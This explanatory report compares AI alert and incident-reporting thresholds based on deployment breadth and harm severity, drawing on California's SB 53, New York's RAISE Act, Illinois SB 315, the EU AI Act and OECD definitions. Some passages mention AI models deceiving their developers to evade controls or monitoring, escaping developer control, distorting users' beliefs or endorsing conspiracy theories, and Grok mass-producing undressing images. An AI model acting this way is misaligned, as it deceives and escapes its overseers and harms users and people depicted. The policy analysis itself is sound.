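# Thresholds for AI Alerts and Incident Reports: Breadth of Deployment and Severity of Harm

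## What alert thresholds are, and what breadth and severity measure

An alert threshold is the point at which one party has to tell another that an AI system has become dangerous or has caused harm. Laws, company policies and agreements between states can all contain such thresholds. Some are based on how many people use a system, others on deaths, injuries or the cost of the damage, and others on what the system can do in tests. Some combine these measures in tiers, with a different duty at each level. An "alert" is any notice to someone able to act on it, including a warning about an unreleased model or a report of a death.

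### Who alerts whom

Incident reports usually go from a developer to a regulator. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only two jurisdictions had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots) as of July 2025. Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires developers of the most heavily trained models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

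According to Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills on the subject have stalled in Congress.

Developers are the obvious people to put under such a duty because they see the most, but they also have the least reason to report what they see. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe a "detection asymmetry" in which the company can watch a model give dangerous help but usually cannot see what the user does next, while the people who could assess the harm never saw the conversation. One partial answer is to let outsiders raise the alarm. Article 90 of the AI Act allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office,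 the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models. The panel can do this when it has grounds to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level, even if no one has been injured yet.

Alerts between governments are the newest arrangement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. (The White House text uses "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.) Neither government defined an incident in the wording that ChinaTechNews quotes. By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing a line for prompt notice of "serious" incidents involving each country's own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).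 The word "serious" implies a severity threshold, though Bessent gave no number. Lee and Hedlin object that a government can only pass on what it knows, and that the leading AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information such a channel would need.

Gomez and colleagues have sketched how a threshold for alerts between countries might work. Their proposed flowchart sorts incidents into three outcomes: escalate if containing the incident takes international coordination, alert if other countries need information or support, and discard otherwise. "Alert" here means only the middle tier, which is narrower than the word's general sense. They applied the flowchart to ten incidents and got five escalations, two alerts and three discards, but they say other assessors might have judged some of the ten differently.

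### Before harm and after harm

A capability alert uses test results to warn about what an AI system could do. For example, a developer's tests might show that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, though the harm may never occur. An incident report is based on an event that has already happened, usually one that hurt someone or damaged something.

The most widely used vocabulary for this divide comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out its definitions. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. A serious AI incident is one where the harm passes a higher bar. The OECD lists four kinds of harm, and the bar moves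 for each of them:

| What suffers | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| People | Injury or harm to health | A death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | A violation of human rights, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | The same, where the violation or breach is serious |
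| Property, communities, environment | Harm | Serious harm |

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses count as hazards because nobody was harmed. A dangerous capability found in testing seems to count too, since Perset and Aranda say hazards can exist at any stage of a system's life, including its design and training. A serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. A disaster is an event that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

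Definitions of "incident" differ on whether to include near misses. Wei and Heim include them, along with events that caused harm, and use "hazard" only for a flaw in the system that has not yet interacted with the outside world. Either definition is workable, but a law or treaty that refers to "incidents" without defining them leaves it unclear whether near misses count. The US–China channel may have this problem.

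The OECD's scheme separates serious incidents from other incidents almost entirely by severity. A single death qualifies, and the definition sets no minimum number of victims or users. Perset and Aranda leave the meaning of "serious" to each jurisdiction. They add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, which is why the definition includes a "series of events", but they give no rule for when to start adding them up. The AI Act's wording is close to the OECD's, but under the Act an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident even if the infringement itself is not serious.

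### Scope thresholds and trigger thresholds

A reporting duty usually has two thresholds, which discussions of AI alerts often conflate. The scope threshold determines which developers or models the duty covers, and the trigger threshold determines which events or findings a covered developer must report.

Measures of size and use mostly set a law's scope. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. SB 53 starts at 10^26 operations and adds duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Measures of harm mostly set the trigger, such as a death under the AI Act or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident under SB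 53.

Revenue and user numbers work well for deciding whom to watch, because they change slowly and a regulator can check them once or twice a year. They work less well for triggering incident reports, because nothing happens to anyone on the day a chatbot gains its ten-millionth user, and the only thing to report is the number. An injury is easier to write a reporting rule for, since it has a date, a place and a victim, and a legislator can set a deadline for reporting it.

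Breadth and severity often serve different purposes, so a law can use both. It can cover only developers with many users and require them to report only grave events. In some cases, though, they are competing options. A scope threshold based on users leaves out a small developer with a very dangerous model, however well the trigger works. A regulator could also use breadth as a trigger, by requiring a new risk assessment each time a system passes a set number of users.

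Triggers can also be based on the number of people affected. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs computer failures at banks and other financial firms, uses triggers of this kind. The DORA thresholds that Gomez and colleagues list include an impact on more than 10% of users or on 100,000 clients, and a disruption longer than 24 hours. A bank with 20 million clients and no failures reports nothing under these rules, because the client threshold counts only clients affected by a failure.

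### Breadth of deployment, breadth of harm and severity

DORA's client count measures breadth of harm, which is how many people an incident has harmed. Breadth of deployment, or reach, is how many people or organisations use a system, whether or not it harms them. Severity is how bad the harm is, in deaths, injuries, lost money or violated rights, and whether anyone can undo it.

The OECD's reporting form records severity, the number of people affected and breadth of deployment separately. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, propose 29 fields for an incident report, seven of them mandatory. Severity is mandatory, on a scale from hazard to disaster. The number of people affected is an optional entry under the quantification of harm. Breadth of deployment is also optional, but the form lists it under "economic context", with the industry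 and business function, and so treats it as part of the system's circumstances rather than part of the harm. Its levels are pilot project, narrow use (one company or city), broad use (one sector or country) and widespread use (several sectors or countries).

Gomez and colleagues instead treat the number of victims as an input to severity, which is why they dropped "affected population size" after considering it as a separate criterion. That is a reasonable way to build a flowchart, and it matches ordinary speech, in which a crash that kills 200 people is more severe than one that kills two. But a single severity score can no longer distinguish one death from a mild harm to thousands, and those two events may call for quite different responses.

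The number of people who use a system can be far larger than the number at risk. According to OpenAI figures cited by Gomez and colleagues, about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. Those figures imply a reach of roughly 700 million people. Neither number measures how badly off any one of the people at risk is, or how much the chatbot contributed.

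### Expected harm

Perset and Aranda describe risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. Their illustration is a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. That example brings in a further quantity, the number of people exposed, and for an AI system the simplest stand-in for it is the number of users. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm:

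**expected harm = users × rate × severity**

The rate is the chance, per user and per week or year, that use of the system leads to a harmful event. Severity is the harm done by one such event. Reach is only one of three factors, and it cannot determine the answer alone because rate and severity differ substantially across systems.

Two imaginary systems make this concrete. All the figures are invented.

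System A is a chatbot with 500 million weekly users. Each user has a one in 10 million chance per week of being seriously injured because of it. That gives 500,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1 injury, or 50 separate serious injuries a week.

System B is an unreleased model with 200 testers. Each year, it has a one in 1,000 chance of enabling an event that kills 50,000 people. That chance applies to the whole group, so the rate per tester is one in 200,000. The expected number of deaths is 200 × 1/200,000 × 50,000, or 50 a year.

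A's 50 serious injuries happen every week and add up to 2,600 a year, while B's yearly figure is 50 expected deaths. The yearly totals are equally bad only if one death counts as much as 52 serious injuries. Their patterns over time differ even more. If A's injuries are independent of one another, most weeks will have between 36 and 64 of them, so anyone who collects reports will know the rate fairly well within a couple of months. B has a 99% chance of going ten years without the event, so a decade without an incident would be almost no evidence that B is safe.

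A threshold of 10 million users flags A and misses B. It would also flag a chatbot with A's reach and a thousandth of its injury rate, which would injure two or three people a year, because a count of users doesn't measure the injury rate. A threshold of more than 50 casualties in one incident flags neither system at first. A's injuries are separate events with one victim each, so they stay below the threshold however many there are. B crosses it only after the event has killed 50,000 people.

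Both gaps might be repaired, but each repair would need more than a count of people. Gomez and colleagues propose a rule for AI that adds together incidents with the same root cause, and DORA already contains such a rule for financial firms. This rule could catch A within days if somebody recognises that the injuries are connected. For B, the only early evidence is what the model can do in tests, and the one-in-1,000 figure would be a judgment about those tests that experts could dispute.

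People who have thought about alert thresholds tend to take one of three positions. On the severity view, an alert is due when harm is grave or irreversible, whatever the number of users. On the breadth view, the most widely used systems deserve the earliest attention, because a small fault in them reaches many people. On the capability view, alerts about the worst dangers must be based on test results, because any report of harm would come too late. The three are compatible, since one law can contain a separate threshold for each.

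## The case for alerting by severity of harm

Supporters of alerting by severity argue that some harms are irreversible. A company that overcharges a million customers can refund them, but it can do nothing for a person its product has killed. Because regulators have limited time, supporters want them to spend it on deaths, serious injuries and ruinous losses, even when few people use the system responsible. They assume that most of the public would choose the same, which seems plausible, although California's legislature cited no opinion survey in the 16 findings it listed in support of SB 53.

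A severity threshold can also cover a system that almost nobody uses. It applies to the imaginary System B, with its 200 testers, from the first day of testing. SB 53 covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its release, and a report to the state must indicate whether the incident involved a model in internal use.

Deaths and financial losses are fairly easy to check, which helps with enforcement. A prosecutor can look at death certificates, hospital records and insurance claims, and the developer can consult the same records to find out whether it had to report. A court would find it harder to decide whether a model's test results made it "dangerous enough" to report.

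A high bar also keeps the number of reports small enough for someone to read them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, released for comment in September 2025, describes the word "serious" as an "important filtering function". The Commission expects that without it, authorities would receive reports on incidents that need no action or attention from them.

### California's SB 53

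Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly (2025) calls SB 53 "very light-touch". Its definitions are in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code and its reporting duty in section 22757.13, both reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

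The scope threshold has two levels. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

All frontier developers must report incidents, whatever their revenue, but the penalty for not reporting applies only to the large ones. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A start-up with a very large model and $100 million in revenue would have to report a death but would face no civil penalty under the act if it didn't.

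The trigger is a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- **Weight theft or tampering:** someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
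- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

The large numbers are in the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident, and the model's part in that incident must take one of three forms:

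- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property loss.

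SB 53 isn't a 50-victim rule throughout, then. One injured person is enough after weight theft or loss of control, and the injury doesn't have to be serious. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and someone breaks a wrist as a result, the developer has to report it. If a model that is under control gives expert help with a chemical attack that seriously injures exactly 50 people, the attack falls one victim short. (On a looser reading of the catastrophe clause, any harm from a risk that could have hurt more than 50 people would count. The stricter reading seems more natural, but the wording doesn't settle it.)

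Property gets much less protection than people. If an agent escaped control and destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, the incident would meet none of the harm-based conditions, and the developer would have to report it only if the deception clause applied. SB 53's whistleblower rules in the Labor Code repeat the definition of an incident but add property damage to the weight-theft clause. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, so the addition doesn't widen what the company must report.

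A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, so it isn't a general duty to warn of danger. Suppose a developer sees from its logs that a user is close to making a nerve agent with a model's help. Section 22757.13 doesn't require the developer to alert anyone, because nobody is hurt yet and the model has deceived no one.

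The report itself is short. It gives the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use, and the developer can amend it later. Members of the public can file reports too, through the portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes, though the office only has to review the developers' reports. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. (Large developers also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.)

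From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which include the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It must favour tests that are simple and that outsiders can verify. The review does not cover "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", so the thresholds of 50 victims and $1 billion will stay the same unless legislators decide on their own initiative to change them.

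### New York and Illinois

New York's reporting requirement was initially broader. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, required developers to report any "safety incident" within 72 hours. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that included events that hurt nobody but suggested that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested.

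The legislature replaced this version before it took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the governor's signature on the amendment to 27 March 2026. The amending bill, A9449, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published in January, repeals the earlier article and copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that the closer match with California may ease compliance for companies subject to rules in several states. One drawback is that a theft of weights no longer counts until it leads to an injury.

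New York kept the shorter deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, which may also be sooner than California's period starts. If a developer had good evidence of an incident on 1 March and confirmed it on 15 March, the New York report would be due by 4 March. The California report would be due on 30 March if "discovering" an incident there means confirming it.

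The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same in both states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which can share them with other government bodies, including the attorney general. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The bill also lets the office consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, so it might be able to require more without a new statute. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

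Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the same four kinds of incident and the same figures. Developers must report within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and the report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. From 2028, large developers must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their safety frameworks, which must cover how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

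According to Greenberg Traurig, the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and many of its duties begin in 2028. The section on incident reports sets no later start date, so the duty to report incidents appears to begin in 2027.

Three states have now adopted the same trigger. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer in the world.

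### The EU's "serious incident"

The AI Act sets a much lower bar than the American laws. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
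- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to require a report under the Act, which sets no minimum for the cost of damage. The Act also covers different companies, because the reporting duty in Article 73 falls on providers of "high-risk" systems. These are defined by their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or product safety, rather than by the amount of computing used to build them.

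Article 55 separately requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice adds specific deadlines.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the time limits for high-risk systems. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. For a death, the limit is 10 days, and suspicion of a causal link is enough to require an immediate report. For a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", it is two days. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

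In several regulated sectors, including medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of rights infringements and leaves deaths and injuries to existing reporting laws. A death caused by a faulty AI diagnostic device may therefore never appear in statistics collected under the Act.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these rules by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version appears to have been published by early October 2026, so the draft is the best available indication of how the Commission reads the law.

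For health, the draft counts any condition that requires a hospital stay, as well as psychological disease serious enough to impair daily functioning. Damage to property must make the item unusable for its purpose and should exceed 5% of its purchase price, while California's threshold for property damage is $1 billion. Under the draft, a ruined delivery robot that cost €30,000 could qualify, although the draft also lists other factors, such as the effect on people's livelihoods.

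Disruption to infrastructure qualifies only if it is irreversible. The draft's examples include the loss of records that nobody can reconstruct and damage to a substation that would take years to replace. A two-day blackout would probably not qualify under this heading if everything worked again afterward, though any deaths during it could qualify under another. Under the draft, a provider that can't yet tell whether the damage is permanent should still submit an initial report within the two-day deadline.

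### How breadth enters a severity rule

"Widespread infringement" depends on how many member states are affected, although the law is mostly about severity. Article 3(61) defines it as a breach of EU law protecting individuals' interests. The breach must either harm the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the company responsible is based, or be of the same kind and committed by one operator in at least three member states at the same time.

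The definition of "widespread" depends on how many countries are affected, not how many people are harmed. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects women could cause a widespread breach with only a few hundred victims if one operator uses it in France, Spain and Poland at the same time. If a German provider's tool unlawfully rejects 100,000 women, all of them in Germany, the breach is not widespread, and the ordinary 15-day limit would apply.

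Breadth also affects the order of the deadlines in Article 73. The article sets its shortest deadline for widespread infringements and infrastructure failures, both of which can affect many people at once, and allows up to 10 days for a single death. Death would come first if the order depended only on how bad the harm is for each victim. The actual order makes sense if fast reports are meant to stop harm that is still spreading.

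The words "likely to harm" in Article 3(61) could have made this an early warning as well, since they cover breaches that haven't hurt anyone yet. The Commission's draft mostly rules that out, because under it Article 73 covers a widespread infringement only if the event is also a serious incident. That interpretation is narrow, since the article lists the two as alternatives, joined by "or".

The draft brings in breadth again for fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require a rights infringement to be serious, so read literally, it might require a report of a single unlawful loan refusal. The Commission would limit the duty to infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", and its examples are systems that exclude whole groups of applicants. A footnote adds that the scale and scope of harm should generally inform how seriousness is judged. Under this guidance,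 a single act of discrimination probably wouldn't have to be reported, though a single death still would.

### When the rules apply

In 2026 the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed its rules for high-risk systems from the original date of 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that fall under safety legislation. The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 is very probably postponed too, since it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties when legislators reached their provisional deal.

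According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the recipient of serious incident reports about them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
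| Harm that triggers a report | One bodily injury after weight theft or loss of control; otherwise more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property loss | Same as California | Same as California | One death or serious harm to one person's health; serious harm to property or the environment; irreversible infrastructure disruption; rights infringement |
| Reportable without harm | Deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Possibly a widespread infringement that is likely to cause harm, though not on the draft guidance's reading |
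| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death |
| Shortest deadline | 24 hours, for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, same condition | 24 hours, same condition | 2 days, for widespread infringement or infrastructure disruption |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | National market surveillance authority |
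| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (apparently) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 (very probably) |

### Does a harm threshold warn too late?

The main objection to severity thresholds is that reports required only after confirmed harm come too late to warn anyone about that harm. A better definition of harm wouldn't fix this. California's 15-day reporting period begins only after someone has been hurt, somebody has connected the injury with a model, and the developer has found out. The last step may be slow, given the detection asymmetry that Gomez and colleagues describe. Shortening the period to 72 hours would save 12 days, but the earlier steps could already have taken months.

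The EU's rules deal with part of this problem. Organisations that use a high-risk system must tell its provider about a serious incident immediately, which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft. SB 53 places no such duty on a developer's customers.

A late report can still prevent harm if the harm would otherwise happen again. If a triage system wrongly rates patients as low-risk, a report of the first death may save later patients. The Commission has this kind of case in mind when it calls Article 73 an "early warning system", since it hopes to spot harmful patterns across reports. But a report after the release of an engineered pathogen comes too late for most of the people it could have helped. SB 53 is weakest in such cases because it sets its highest threshold, more than 50 victims, for weapons and large attacks, where waiting for the first event does the most harm.

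SB 53's findings suggest that legislators also wanted incident reporting to help the government respond when advanced capabilities "emerge" that may threaten the public. Of the four kinds of incident the law covers, only deception can prompt such a response before anyone is hurt.

Defenders of harm thresholds reply that companies need to know what the law requires of them. New York's original act makes this difficult by requiring developers to report an event "suggesting" that a model could cause critical harm. A cautious legal department may report every odd output while another reports nothing, and a court would struggle to decide which was right. Some critics think that even SB 53 goes too far in covering possible harms. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, which complained that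 the bill makes developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of "actual, demonstrable harms".

This reply has some merit, but harm thresholds are less certain than they seem. Deaths are usually easy to count, but it may take a long trial to decide whether a model "materially contributed" to them or whether human oversight was "meaningful". The deception clause is even vaguer, but three legislatures accepted it, presumably because they thought the danger justified the uncertainty.

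The other defence of a high bar is that it limits regulators' workload, an argument that is stronger in Europe than in the United States. Article 73 could apply to every maker of a hiring tool or credit-scoring system on the EU market, so national authorities plausibly need a filter. The American laws cover far fewer models. Crowell & Moring say only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If a wider trigger produced one report per model per week, a hypothetical and fairly high rate, 30 models would generate 1,560 reports a year, or six per working day, and a small office could read them all. With 200 models, it would receive 40 a day, and the case for a high bar would be much stronger.

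## The case for alerting by breadth of deployment

Under a harm threshold, a regulator has nothing to count until somebody gets hurt, but a company can count its users from the day it releases a product, and most companies already do. Supporters of alerts based on breadth of deployment accept that a large user count isn't itself a harm. They argue that a fault too small to notice in one conversation can matter a great deal when 100 million people have similar conversations, and they want someone to check the most widely used systems before the harm shows up in statistics.

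Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. A chatbot selects and frames the facts its users see, so a bias in the model can gradually change what they believe. Their examples include a model that argues against AI regulation whenever asked about it, one that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, and one that gives misleading answers about climate change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 million voters ask a chatbot about a referendum and its slant changes the vote of one in 200. That moves 100,000 votes, which could decide a close result, and hardly any of those voters would know the chatbot had influenced them.

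Harm of this kind comes from ordinary use, without anyone hacking or tricking the model, so safeguards against malicious users do little to prevent it. The model does not have to be advanced, since a mediocre one can be just as biased. The harm is also ongoing and spread thinly over many people, so there is no event to report, and a rule triggered only by a death or a billion-dollar loss would never apply to it.

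### Evidence that small effects add up

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the best-known figures on vulnerable users. It estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues apply this figure to psychosis, mania and suicidal ideation together, but OpenAI counted explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent separately, at 0.15%, and signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT also at 0.15%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two.

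These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of the people counted would have had symptoms anyway, and OpenAI offered no comparison with people who don't use chatbots. It also cautioned that the categories overlap and that its system flags some people wrongly, as any test for a rare condition does. Estimating the harm would require knowing how often a bad reply made someone worse. OpenAI said that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, but it didn't publish the rate itself.

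The figures are better evidence of how much can depend on one design decision. If a new version of the model gave worse replies to 1% of those 560,000 people, it would affect 5,600 vulnerable people every week. OpenAI can replace the default model for all its users within days, so a mistake could quickly reach them all.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, using software that kept individual users' messages private. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on personal values. Severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality was the most common severe problem, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in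 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 such conversations daily.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they usually couldn't see what users did next. But they found some users who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others who regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms "thumbs up" more often than average. This is probably the study's most useful finding for the breadth view, since people seldom complain about a conversation they enjoyed. A regulator who relied on complaints or incident reports would miss most of these cases.

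The harm was much more visible with Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X. From late December 2025, growing numbers of X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She identified about 6,700 an hour, or some 160,000 over the day, as sexually suggestive or "nudifying". The other five leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour.

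This was one researcher's count on one day, and "sexually suggestive" covers more than nudity, but the gap is still very large. Websites that undress people in photographs already existed, but Grok made the same function available to everyone on a major social network. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't cover any of this, since it requires bodily injury, a catastrophe or deception of the developer.

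### Reach in the AI Act

The AI Act already treats wide use as a source of risk. Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and its reach. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The "or" seems to mean that a widely used model could qualify even if its capabilities are ordinary.

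The Act's binding text gives reach a weaker role. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and mentions reach as one way such a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market. On this wording, wide use may make a capable model more dangerous but not be enough by itself to create systemic risk. Röttger and colleagues think the Act allows the Commission to take reach into account, and propose it as one criterion among several. A designation based only on user numbers would be more open to legal challenge.

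Under Article 51, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, a model can acquire systemic-risk status in two ways. It can have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Or the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. In making that decision, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. *GPAI models and risk levels of AI models*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, lists seven. Five cover the model itself, including its size, training data and test results, and two cover its use.

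The first criterion on use is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission must presume such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The second criterion is the number of registered end-users, for which the text gives no figure.

The Act presumes that a model has a high market impact once it reaches 10,000 business users, but market impact is only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model. The wording refers to businesses that have access, so a firm that signed up but never sent a request might count. A model with 9,000 business customers and 50 million consumers wouldn't meet the presumption, although the Commission could give weight to the 50 million under the separate criterion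 for the number of end-users.

Designation matters for alerts because it brings the provider under the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents. The user counts in Annex XIII therefore help determine which providers have this duty, but the trigger for a report is still a serious incident.

### The 45 million threshold and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has a simpler rule. Online search engines must publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, as Pinsent Masons explain, and those with 45 million or more, about a tenth of the EU's population, can be designated "very large". A designated service must assess the risks it creates for minors, mental well-being, elections and other public interests. It must also have a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data. Designation doesn't require evidence that the service has harmed anyone.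 This is about as close as current law comes to an alert based on breadth, since the published user count is the notice that starts the process.

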